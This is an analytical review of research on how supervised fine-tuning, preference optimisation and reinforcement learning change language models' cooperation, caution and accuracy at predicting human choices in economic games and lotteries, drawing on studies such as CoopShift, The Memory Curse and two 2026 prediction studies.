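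### Which stage of training did the experiment test?

The researchers used only SFT, which they acknowledge is just the first stage of RLHF, but they say it was enough to change the models' behaviour. The experiment is therefore evidence that training on example answers can make a model choose more cautiously. It provides no direct evidence about preference optimisation. The training data would have suited that method, since each question came with a better and a worse answer. Tuning one copy of Mistral on the better answers and another with DPO on the same pairs would have shown whether the training method matters.

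The experiment also provides little evidence about pretrained models, because the model that Ouyang and colleagues call the "base model" was already a chat model, as were the other four. In the appendix to their 2024 version, they describe Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 as having gone through RLHF.

In that version they fine-tuned a different Mistral model, OpenPipe's *mistral-ft-optimized-1227*, which they called unaligned. According to its model page, it was a merge of four models that other developers had already fine-tuned, including Intel's neural-chat-7b-v3-3. The developer mlabonne says in *NeuralHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B* that the makers of an earlier neural-chat release described an RLHF process. The "unaligned" model may therefore have contained some preference optimisation.

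The 2024 and 2025 versions name different starting models but report identical ethics scores for Mistral and identical investment forecasts. At least some of the later results may therefore come from the earlier model. If so, the regression may compare the change in one model's ethics score with the change in another model's stakes.

Despite these limits, *Position* (2025), which argues that language models are dangerously cautious about health, cites the study for the idea that ethical alignment may suppress valuable risk-taking.

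Zephyr-7B-Beta is a partial counterexample from the survey itself. Its developers built it from Mistral's pretrained model using SFT and then DPO. It rated its willingness to take risks at 8.11 out of 10, the highest of all 50 models, but called itself risk-averse in 99% of its answers to the direct question. Its choices were moderate, with a Gneezy-Potters stake of $3.62, a little below the survey average, and 61% of its money in stocks. Zephyr shows that a model can go through preference optimisation and still rate itself as very willing to take risks. The survey did not include its SFT version, so we can't tell whether DPO made it bolder or more cautious.

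## Comparing the base, demonstration-tuned and preference-tuned versions of the same model in play

Zephyr's SFT version is also public, and Liu and colleagues included it in the most direct test so far of how each stage of training affects cooperation. DPO raised Zephyr's contributions in the public goods game from 54% to 89%, but lowered how often it donated in the donation game from 27% to 15%. Across the seven model lineages in the experiment, most of the average change in cooperation appeared at SFT, before any preference optimisation.

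### Seven lineages and 84 sets of payoffs

The other lineages are SmolLM2, OLMo-3, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath, Tülu 3 (which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1) and Nemotron-Cascade (which Nvidia built on Alibaba's Qwen3). All the models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The stage after SFT was DPO in four lineages, RLHF in InternLM2 and Nemotron, and reinforcement learning on mathematics in DeepSeekMath. The averages below for "preference-tuned" models include DeepSeekMath, although its last stage did not use preferences.

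Each of the 21 models played seven games with 84 sets of payoffs in all. In the one-shot version, the prompt mentioned neither past nor future rounds, and each model answered 20 times. In the repeated version, groups of two, three or five copies of a model played each other for 200 rounds. They did this five times with the last 2 rounds visible and five times with the last 40, making 17,640 repeated games. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and set long-run points as the goal.

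These are the average cooperation rates with 40 rounds visible. The traveler's dilemma has more than two options, so its row gives the average claim on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100 (the highest).

| Game | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Common-pool resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
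| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |
| Traveler's dilemma (claim) | 40 | 67 | 62 |

SFT models cooperated less than base models in 66 of 68 sets of payoffs, and preference-tuned models cooperated less than base models in 64. These counts include the trust game but not the traveler's dilemma. The step from SFT to preference tuning changed the average by less than 8 percentage points in every game. The fall in donations from 14% to 10% is small in percentage points, but it cuts the odds of donating by about a third.

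Fewer donations also lower average earnings. In one setting, each player starts a round with 2 points and can give up 0.6 so that the two others receive 0.6 each. Players earn an average of 2.32 points in a group that donates 54% of the time and 2.06 in a group that donates 10% of the time.

Of the seven games, the assurance game is the closest to an investment. Its only risk is that too few others will join, so a player who takes the sure payoff is being cautious about what the others will do. The rate of joining fell from 87% in the base models to 76% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose slightly after preference optimisation, so preference optimisation did not make these models more cautious on average.

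The post-trained models also joined more often when success paid more. When it paid 40% more than the sure amount, preference-tuned models joined 85% of the time, almost as often as base models. When it paid 10% more, they joined 70% of the time, while base models stayed at 87%. Whether 70% is too cautious is debatable. If a project needs all three players and pays 10% more than the sure amount, joining is worthwhile only if the chance that both partners join is above 91%. The averages combine runs in which nearly everyone joined with runs in which few did, so they don't show the chance a typical player faced.

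### Where the fall in public goods contributions comes from

The average fall from 58% to 38% in the public goods game does not describe a typical lineage. These are the contribution rates for each, averaged over four payoff levels:

| Lineage | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% (mathematics training) |
| Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% |
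| Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| OLMo-3 | 10% | 7% | 13% |

Three base models contributed almost every time, whatever the payoffs, and each dropped by more than 60 percentage points at SFT. These three account for all of the decline in the average. In the other four lineages, contributions rose on average from 28% to 38% at SFT and to 47% after preference optimisation. Every preference-tuned model in these four contributed more than its base model.

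The second set of averages should not replace the first, because dropping lineages after seeing the results can easily mislead. But the two sets show opposite trends, and the choice between them depends on whether a base model that contributes 99% of the time is cooperating or merely repeating a label. In the donation game, the same four lineages still show a decline, though a weaker one, from 23% to 16% and then to 13%.

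The small average difference between SFT and preference-tuned models also hides large changes in opposite directions. In the public goods game, contributions rose by 35 points in Zephyr and fell by 32 in DeepSeekMath. Without DeepSeekMath, the average contribution rises by 4 points instead of falling by 1.

### The trust game

The trust game needs separate treatment because its cooperation rate combines two roles, investor and receiver. An investor starts with 10 points and either keeps them or invests them with two receivers, who can each return between 6 and 9 points, depending on the setting. The investor profits if both repay but loses points if only one does. If both receivers are equally likely to repay, investing is profitable on average only when that likelihood exceeds 83% for repayments of 6 points each, or 56% for repayments of 9.

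A group scores 33% if the investor always invests and neither receiver would repay, but 67% if the investor never invests and both receivers would repay. A lower score after post-training could therefore reflect less trusting investors, less trustworthy receivers or both. Liu and colleagues report that demonstration-tuned and preference-tuned models both scored below base models on average, and that preference-tuned models scored 0.2 points higher than demonstration-tuned models with 40 rounds visible.

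For one lineage, Nemotron, the paper gives averages both with and without the trust game, and the difference implies trust-game scores of about 97% for the base model, 48% after SFT and 39% after RLHF. The base model's copies were therefore nearly always willing to invest and to repay, while the RLHF model's copies must often have declined to do at least one of these.

### The memory curse

A longer record of past rounds can keep old defections in view, though it could also help players build trust. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a decline in cooperation when models can see more past rounds. The study tested seven chat models in four games lasting up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible. Cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or above in the other 10.

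Some declines were large. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma decisions when shown two past rounds and in 21% when shown 80. Others were slight, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 38% to 35% in the trust game. Models usually cooperated less with no history than with a little. Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated 3% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when shown no past rounds and 100% of the time when shown one.

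A long record might matter because it is more likely to contain an accidental defection. Suppose three players each defect by accident in 1% of rounds. The chance that the record contains at least one defection is 6% after two rounds and 70% after 40. A player who reacts to any visible defection will react far more often with the longer record, and the other players will then see that reaction in the record.

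To test whether prompt length caused the decline in cooperation, the researchers gave five models 80 rounds of trust-game history but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five, so length alone cannot explain the decline. The models' written reasoning also seems to contribute. In the game with the largest difference for Llama-3.3-70B, with 80 rounds visible, the model cooperated every time when it answered immediately but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first.

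The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, already a chat model, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its contributions rose from 50% to nearly 100%. Its trust-game score rose from 35% to 100%, although none of the examples came from that game. The researchers selected examples for their style of reasoning, not the action chosen, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Either way, fine-tuning on example answers can raise cooperation, so a decline at SFT must depend on what the examples contain.

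CoopShift, the later experiment, tests how the curse changes with training. Liu and colleagues measured how much each model's cooperation rate changed when it could see 40 past rounds instead of 2, averaged over six games, leaving out the traveler's dilemma. Cooperation fell by 1.2 percentage points for base models, 8.1 for SFT models and 10.9 for preference-tuned models. Every SFT and preference-tuned model cooperated less with the longer record, while five of the seven base models cooperated slightly more or the same.

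SFT therefore accounts for 6.9 of the 9.8 points by which the decline grew. These estimates are very uncertain because there are only seven lineages. The paper's means and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of −13.7 to −0.2 points for the SFT step, barely excluding zero. The interval for the further 2.8 points at the preference stage is −6.9 to +1.2, so preference optimisation could have deepened the memory curse considerably or eased it a little.

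The lineages again differ in ways that matter for interpretation:

| Lineage | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |

SmolLM2's base model shows no memory curse, but it picks the cooperative option almost every time in most of the games, so this is hardly evidence that it responds to defection with forgiveness. Its SFT version may be the first to react to the history of play at all. Nemotron is a better example of post-training amplifying an existing reaction, because its base model already reacted to a longer history and each later stage reacted more strongly. InternLM2's memory curse was weaker after post-training.

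### One-shot choices and repeated play

A developer who tested only single decisions would see a different effect of preference tuning than one who tested repeated play. In the one-shot public goods game, preference-tuned models contributed an average of 8.6 points more than SFT models, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 15. In repeated play with 40 rounds visible, they contributed 0.8 points less.

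| Game | Preference-tuned minus SFT, one-shot | Preference-tuned minus SFT, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Common-pool resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Trust | −3.9 | +0.2 |

The pattern is clearest in the volunteer's dilemma, where all seven lineages shifted in the same direction. In the public goods game, the shift from +8.6 to −0.8 varied so much between lineages that its interval easily includes zero. A model that opens generously but is slower to forgive could produce such a reversal. The prompts could also have caused it, because only the repeated version included an instruction to maximise long-run points.

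Liu and colleagues gave SFT and preference-tuned models the same records from earlier public goods games and asked for one new decision each. When the prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, the SFT models contributed an average of 41.9% of the time and the preference-tuned models 41.4%.

Both the SFT and preference-tuned models reacted strongly to the records of past play. When the researchers hid the records, contributions were 16 points higher for SFT models and 22 points higher for preference-tuned ones. When the prompt announced a final round, the order reversed, with differences of 16 points for SFT models and 12 for preference-tuned ones. The interval for that reversal includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show reliably which models react more to past play.

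The models responded to the record even in the final round, when a selfish player has no use for it. People do the same when they cooperate only with those who have cooperated before.

### Seven stages of one model

Nvidia released more intermediate versions of Nemotron than most developers do. This allowed Liu and colleagues to follow the lineage through four further stages of reinforcement learning, each of which rewarded a different skill. These are the average cooperation rates over six games, again without the traveler's dilemma:

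| Stage | One-shot | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Qwen3) | 58% | 61% | 54% |
| SFT | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| RLHF | 51% | 59% | 39% |
| Following instructions | 66% | 68% | 56% |
| Mathematics | 63% | 69% | 58% |
| Programming | 60% | 63% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 60% | 65% | 54% |

RLHF raised cooperation in one-shot games by 12 points and lowered it in repeated games by 7. The next training stage rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers, which had nothing to do with sharing or trust. It raised cooperation in repeated games by 17 points, more than the combined drop from SFT and RLHF.

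Payoffs mattered less after the model was trained on instructions. In five of the games, cooperation fell by about 13 points between the most and least favourable payoffs after RLHF, but by less than 1 after training on instructions. This counts against the guess that such training makes a model take the instruction to maximise long-run points more seriously, since that model should also pay attention to the payoffs. The response to payoffs returned during the mathematics and programming stages, while cooperation stayed high.

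The base and finished models both cooperate 54% of the time, so comparing only those two would miss how cooperation changed during post-training. The finished model also has a stronger memory curse than the base model (−10.4 points compared with −6.4). These results come from one lineage with a fixed order of stages, so we can't tell whether instruction training would have raised cooperation without RLHF before it. They do show that low cooperation after RLHF need not be permanent, and that the effect of "reinforcement learning" depends on what developers reward.

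### Does post-training make models selfish?

Post-trained models' lower average cooperation may reflect a sensitivity to incentives that base models mostly lacked, rather than a loss of generosity. In the public goods game, a player who understands the payoffs has less reason to contribute as the return on each contributed unit halves from 0.8 to 0.4. Over that range, contributions fell from 60% to 57% for base models, from 43% to 34% for SFT models, and from 42% to 31% for preference-tuned models.

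That explanation fits some lineages better than others. The Tülu 3 base model contributed about 98% of the time at every payoff, while its SFT version contributed 51% of the time at the highest return and 26% at the lowest. SmolLM2's SFT version hardly responded, contributing between 35% and 41% of the time. In the volunteer's dilemma, OLMo-3's base model responded much more strongly than its SFT version.

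Some apparent responses to payoffs may have another cause. In the common-pool game, the mathematics-trained DeepSeekMath held back 9% of the time at both the lowest and highest temptation to take more, but about 35% of the time at the two levels in between. A sensible response to temptation would not rise and then fall like this. The researchers added the two middle levels after the original set of payoffs, so perhaps some other detail of the experiment changed at the same time.

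A habit of choosing the first option, which could explain SmolLM2's base results, might also account for part of the wider difference between base and post-trained models. In *The Memory Curse*, the label A0 stood for contributing in the public goods game and A3 stood for the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma. CoopShift may have used a similar order. Among CoopShift's seven base models, those that contributed most tended to make the lowest claims, with a correlation of about −0.8. Training that weakened the habit would lower contributions and raise claims, as happened in SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3.

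Liu and colleagues defend the base results by noting that base models follow the same procedure as the others, giving a rationale and then an action. InternLM2's and Nemotron's base models also reduced their cooperation by 7.6 and 6.0 points when they saw more history, so some base models respond to the record. This fairly answers the charge that all base behaviour is noise, but it doesn't address the three base models that contribute almost every time. A base model might also copy the actions that fill a long record without weighing them. Researchers can't always tell copying from weighing by the answers alone, which is one reason to look inside the network, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did with Llama.

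The most informative base models are probably those of Nemotron and OLMo-3, because their choices varied from game to game. Nemotron's base model donated 1% of the time, contributed to the public good 16% of the time, volunteered 91% of the time and joined the assurance project nearly every time. OLMo-3's rates were 2%, 10%, 57% and 96%. Both models rarely gave money when keeping it always paid more, and nearly always joined the assurance project, where joining paid best if others joined too.

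After SFT, Nemotron's public goods contributions rose to 53% and OLMo-3's remained low, so the two models did not become uniformly more selfish. Both became less willing to join the assurance project, with Nemotron's rate falling from 100% to 60% and OLMo-3's from 96% to 75%. A selfish player who expects the others to join should join as well, so this drop looks more like strategic caution than selfishness. After preference optimisation, Nemotron joined more often again (69%) and OLMo-3 less often (68%). These results varied widely between runs and come from just two lineages, so they only suggest hypotheses for further experiments.

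Lower cooperation can be better for the group. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough and any others waste their money. When volunteering cost seven eighths of the benefit, copies of SmolLM2's base model volunteered 99.5% of the time, which left each with about 13% of the benefit. Copies of its SFT version volunteered 37% of the time. If they chose independently, someone volunteered in 75% of rounds and each copy kept about 43% of the benefit on average, more than three times as much as the base copies.

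Telling models that there would be future rounds increased restraint in the common-pool game by 6 points in base models, 14 in SFT models and 25 in preference-tuned models. Models that considered only the current round would not have become more restrained. The prompt had no such effect in the public goods game, so the increase may have more to do with how a model interprets a particular prompt than with general foresight.

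### Training Kimi on games against its copy

The lineages in CoopShift were trained on many kinds of examples and rewards, few of which related to games. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment with a much simpler reward, the points a model earned in prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The researchers took Kimi K2.6, an already post-trained chat model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on those points, using no human preferences or reward model.

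In one of the 32 prompts, two market stalls decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. Each stall earns 1 point if both hold and nothing if both slash. If only one slashes, it earns 2 points and the other loses 1. Some other prompts raised the payoff for defecting alone from 2 points to 10. None of the prompts contained the word "cooperate", "defect" or "prisoner", but Kimi reliably recognised the game as a prisoner's dilemma.

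At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. An answer's grade was the average number of points its choice earned against the other 15, and training made answers with above-average grades more likely. This grading rule itself favours defection. If 90% of a large group of answers cooperate, a cooperating answer earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, and a defecting answer earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Defection still earns more than cooperation as it spreads, even though the group's average falls from 0.9 towards zero.

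Training had converged after 70 steps. In the researchers' sample answers to the market-stall prompt, Kimi held its price at steps 1 and 35, arguing that an identical copy would make the same choice. At step 70 it slashed its price, arguing that this would earn more whatever the copy did.

Those two arguments correspond to rival theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and since one copy's choice doesn't affect the other's, it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory also considers what a choice is evidence of. Cooperating is evidence that the other copy will cooperate too, which can make it the better choice.

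Kimi was rewarded for its moves in the games, but the training also changed its stated views about rationality. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked which decision theory is correct. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers switched from the evidential to the causal side and 2 switched the other way. When it was asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, none of its 20 answers was yes before training, and 18 of 20 were afterwards.

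The researchers chose this setup to make the effect easy to observe, and they doubt that developers would train a commercial model on games like the twin prisoner's dilemma. They also expect the pressure to defect to be weaker and noisier in more realistic tasks with several models. A different grading rule could reverse that pressure. If each answer earned the combined points of both players, two cooperators would score 2, a mixed pair 1 and two defectors 0. Cooperating would then add a point whatever the copy did, so the same algorithm would train the model to cooperate.

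## Base and aligned models as predictors of what people choose

Some of the base models in CoopShift picked the same action almost every time, so it is hard to tell from their play whether they had learned anything about how people behave. Researchers can test this by giving a model the record of a real person's game and checking how well it predicts that person's next choice. Two large studies did this in 2026, and both found that post-training often makes predictions worse. The studies appear to disagree about one-shot games and gambles.

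### From a person's game to a prediction

Suppose a person has played six rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Shapira and colleagues give the model a prompt that describes the rules and the person's role, lists the six rounds, and stops where the seventh choice would appear. They then read the probability the model assigns to each action word and compare it with what the person chose.

Playing a game and predicting how people will play it are different tasks. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who defected once and then cooperated in every later round. A model that plays this way could still predict people well if it expects them to be more forgiving. If a model always makes the theoretically best move, its own moves will be poor predictions of what people do whenever they choose differently.

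Shapira and colleagues' standard prompt puts the model in the participant's position and doesn't mention prediction, so the model's probabilities could be read either as predictions of what the participant chose or as the model's own choice. This ambiguity doesn't seem to affect the comparison between base and aligned models much. In the bargaining and negotiation games, base models predicted better than their aligned versions in 101 of 106 comparisons with the standard prompt, and in 105 of 108 when the prompt explicitly asked what a participant had decided.

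The researchers scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and people's choices. This measure ignores how high the probabilities are overall. For example, suppose two people accept an offer and two reject one. One model gives these four decisions acceptance probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and another gives 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Both have a correlation of 0.89, although the second predicts far fewer acceptances. A higher correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more cooperative or more cautious.

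### Ten thousand decisions in repeated games

Shapira and colleagues compared how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of repeated game. In the bargaining game, players take turns proposing how to split a sum that usually loses value with each round. In the persuasion game, a seller recommends products of varying quality over 20 rounds, and the person decides each time whether to buy. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers. The matrix games are a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and a ten-round coordination game like battle of the sexes, where one player prefers the opera and the other prefers football. All the people played against language models, but only those in the matrix games knew that their opponent might be one.

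The researchers also tested the models on one-shot matrix games and on lotteries with no other player. These are the numbers of pairs in which each model had the higher correlation, after they removed pairs that rarely gave valid answers or predicted poorly:

| Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
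| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's choices better than aligned models in 213 of the 235 repeated-game comparisons, but some of the margins were small. In the matrix games, the median gap in correlation was only 0.04 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.11 for those with at least 14 billion. In bargaining, the corresponding gaps were 0.22 and 0.36.

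The pairs are also not independent, since 32 of the 120 come from Alibaba's Qwen family. But base models won most of their comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, so the result doesn't depend on Qwen.

Prompt format could also have explained the base models' advantage, because each model in the main comparison received the format it was designed for. When both models in a pair received the same plain text, base models still won five comparisons for every one they lost. When both received the aligned model's chat format, which the base model had never been trained on, the ratio was 5.3 to 1. Both ratios are lower than the 9.7 to 1 in the main comparison, so format may have contributed to the advantage, but most of the advantage remained.

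In the first round of the repeated games, before there was any history, aligned models beat base models at predicting people's choices by 61 comparisons to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Only the bargaining lead is clearly larger than chance would produce. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

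### Approved behaviour and actual behaviour

Shapira and colleagues explain these results by arguing that alignment teaches models how people think they should behave, at the expense of how they actually behave. Raters reward answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but people in repeated games also bluff and retaliate. An aligned model would therefore predict people's choices less accurately once players have earlier moves to retaliate against than in a one-shot game, where they have less reason to depart from the textbook answer.

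Researchers compared the models' predictions for one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The aligned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models' predictions. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium.

However, this argument treats equilibrium play and cooperation as one standard. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, which a rater who values cooperation is unlikely to reward. Aligned models also predicted people better in these dilemmas, winning 57 pairs to the base models' 14. Raters may favour the textbook case for defection, or example answers may include it, so a model that moves closer to equilibrium has not necessarily become more cooperative.

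Equilibrium also poorly predicts how people played these games. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected the data, 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games, for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They measured how far each theory closed the gap in accuracy between random guessing and a neural network trained on the choices. Equilibrium closed 24% of that gap. A theory in which players think one step ahead, make random errors and dislike risk closed 82%. The aligned models may have predicted better because they captured some of these features.

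The published one-shot results are also inconsistent. The appendix to Shapira and colleagues' paper lists each model's correlation with people's choices, and none is above 0.16. The researchers' usual filter keeps a pair of models only if at least one reaches 0.3, so it should have removed every pair, but they report 71 valid pairs. The appendix probably contains an error, but until someone corrects it, the one-shot result deserves less confidence than the others.

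Repetition is a simpler explanation than retaliation for base models' advantage in repeated games. A person who has turned down three offers may well turn down a fourth, and a base model, trained to continue text, could predict this from the pattern without modeling strategy. Base models lose their advantage in the first round, when there is no pattern to continue. Shapira and colleagues leave open which aspect of repeated play is responsible.

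The results also suggest the narrowing that the formula for preference optimisation predicts, but narrowing alone doesn't explain some of the largest changes. In bargaining, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions. The aligned version's correlation was −0.27, so it tended to give higher chances of acceptance to the offers that people rejected. If training had shifted the log-odds of accepting by the same amount everywhere, the model would still have ranked the offers in the same order, so post-training must have altered how it responds to the offer or to the history.

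### Lotteries described in words

Aligned models beat base models 62 to 28 at predicting people's lottery choices, but this doesn't show that aligned models are more risk-averse. A model can correctly predict that 65% of people will pick the safer option, whatever its own attitude to risk.

The lotteries are also unsuited to measuring risk aversion. They come from *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025), which described each gamble in words, without amounts or probabilities. In one, option A paid 1 for certain, while option B paid 5 with a probability of 23% and 2 otherwise. Option B always pays more, but the description of A mentioned its consistency, and the description of B mentioned risk-takers who want the excitement of a larger gain, so a careful reader could reasonably choose A. Marantz and Plonsky write that with such descriptions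 "almost any behavior may be considered 'rational'". This weakens the claim that aligned models did well here because people followed the normative answer, since the descriptions don't determine one.

Much of the aligned models' advantage came from pairs in which the base model predicted badly. Google's Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.12 as a base model and 0.61 after alignment. But most of the base models that reached 0.7 did better than their aligned versions. Qwen2-72B, for example, scored 0.81 as a base model and 0.72 after alignment. Selecting base models for their high scores biases this comparison in their favour, though probably not by enough to explain it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment helps with lotteries partly because it teaches models to follow instructions, and that seems a better explanation than a change in attitudes to risk.

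### Twenty-six million responses

The second study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), covers far more than games. The researchers assembled transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, in which 208,021 participants gave about 26 million responses. The tasks range from recognising English words to contributing to a public good. The models tested came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families.

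The score for each prediction was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual response, so lower scores are better. If someone cooperates, a model that gave cooperation an 80% chance scores 0.22, and one that gave it a 20% chance scores 1.61. Unlike a correlation, this score penalises a model for overestimating or underestimating how often people give a response overall, and for being overconfident.

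Binz and colleagues measured the effect of post-training in each experiment using Cohen's d, the average difference between the base and post-trained models' scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Post-training made predictions worse by an average of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the effect was smallest in economic games, at 0.06, compared with 0.12 in reasoning tasks and 0.18 in experiments on language.

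An effect of 0.06 is tiny. If the scores are normally distributed and we draw one at random from each model, the post-trained model's score will be worse about 52% of the time.

Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the decline. A model that became more certain without changing its most likely answer would match people's choices as often as before, but the post-trained models matched them less often. The gap has also grown, from 0.02 for instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5, mainly while the base models were getting better at predicting people.

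Further training can also improve predictions. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a Llama model that researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in earlier experiments. It predicted people's choices in new tasks better than its base model did, by 0.28. The loss of accuracy in ordinary chat models therefore comes from what developers train them on rather than from fine-tuning itself.

Neither study includes commercial models such as Claude, because their base versions are not public. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested how well some of these models predict people's play in one game from their choices in others, and the newest model was not always the most accurate. For investments in a trust game, GPT-4.1's error was 21.0 and Claude Opus 5's was 26.4, although Opus 5 had a slightly lower average error over all the games (17.7 against 18.1).

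### Do the two studies conflict?

Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choice. This appears to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' finding that it improved predictions for lotteries and one-shot games.

Part of the answer is that the "economic games" category used by Binz and colleagues includes both repeated matrix games and one-shot games, and Shapira and colleagues got opposite results on these two types. A loss on the repeated games and a gain on the one-shot games could average out to as little as 0.06, but we can't tell from the overall figure whether this happened.

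The two studies also gave their models different information. Binz and colleagues' prompts contain a participant's whole session, and each person in the one-shot games played 20 of them, so the prompts included that person's choices in earlier games. Shapira and colleagues presented each one-shot game by itself and compared the model's answer with the share of people who chose each option. If base models are especially good at picking up an individual's habits, they could predict better than aligned models in the first study and worse in the second. Removing the earlier games from Binz and colleagues' transcripts would show whether this explains the different results.

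Whether base or tuned models predict better may also depend on how much people agree with one another. *SimBench* (2025) compared 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on predicting how a group's answers divide between the options. On a scale where 100 is perfect, tuning improved the predictions by up to 40 points when most people gave the same answer, but made them worse when people were divided. For a question with two options, the break-even point is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Some of the difference may come from the method, because the researchers asked the tuned models to state percentages but used token probabilities for the base models.

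None of these comparisons separates SFT from preference optimisation. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compares models at successive stages of training on a different task, answering open-ended questions. The answers were already strikingly similar after SFT, before any preference optimisation. If the same narrowing makes models worse at predicting people, SFT may be responsible for much of the decline. Developers have released the SFT versions of several models in Shapira and colleagues' set, including OLMo-3, so researchers could check this by giving those versions the same 10,050 decisions.

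## Tracing the source: swapped tuning data and readings from inside the network

Comparing successive versions of a model shows when a habit first appears in its answers, but not whether the new training data created the habit or brought out something the pretrained model had already learned. To find out, some researchers have swapped tuning data between different pretrained models. Others have measured the network's leanings layer by layer.

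### A preference for sure gains

The data-swapping experiments grew out of research on the certainty effect, which is people's extra liking for a guaranteed outcome. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, adapted a classic test by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and gave models pairs of choices like these:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
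| Second choice | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain |

Option A pays more on average both times ($800 against $750, then $3,200 against $3,000). A risk-averse player may still prefer B, but should then prefer it in both choices. If u is the player's utility and u(0) = 0, B is better in the second choice when

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

In the first choice, B is better when 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), which is the same condition with both sides divided by four. Many people still choose A the first time and B the second.

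The researchers scored each model by how much more often it chose B when B was certain than when it wasn't. A model that picks B 90% of the time when B is certain and 70% of the time when it isn't scores 0.20. A model so risk-averse that it always takes B, the smaller prize, scores zero, so the score measures the effect of certainty and not risk aversion in general.

| Model family | Pretrained | Tuned |
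|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 0.00 | 0.24 (text-davinci-002), 0.67 (text-davinci-003) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| T5 (Google) | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The tuned models scored higher in all three families, although the difference for T5 was not statistically significant. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that both instruction tuning (another name for SFT) and RLHF can amplify such biases. Their evidence about RLHF is the rise from 0.24 for text-davinci-002, which they understood to have gone through only instruction tuning, to 0.67 for text-davinci-003, which they understood to have gone through RLHF. But OpenAI has not published exactly how its models differ. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt, since text-davinci-003 scored only 0.43 when given one example of the question format.

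The pretrained models' low scores are harder to interpret. In a related test about choosing products, the original GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time. The researchers presented the lotteries in every order, so a model that chose by position would score zero for the certainty effect regardless of the money at stake.

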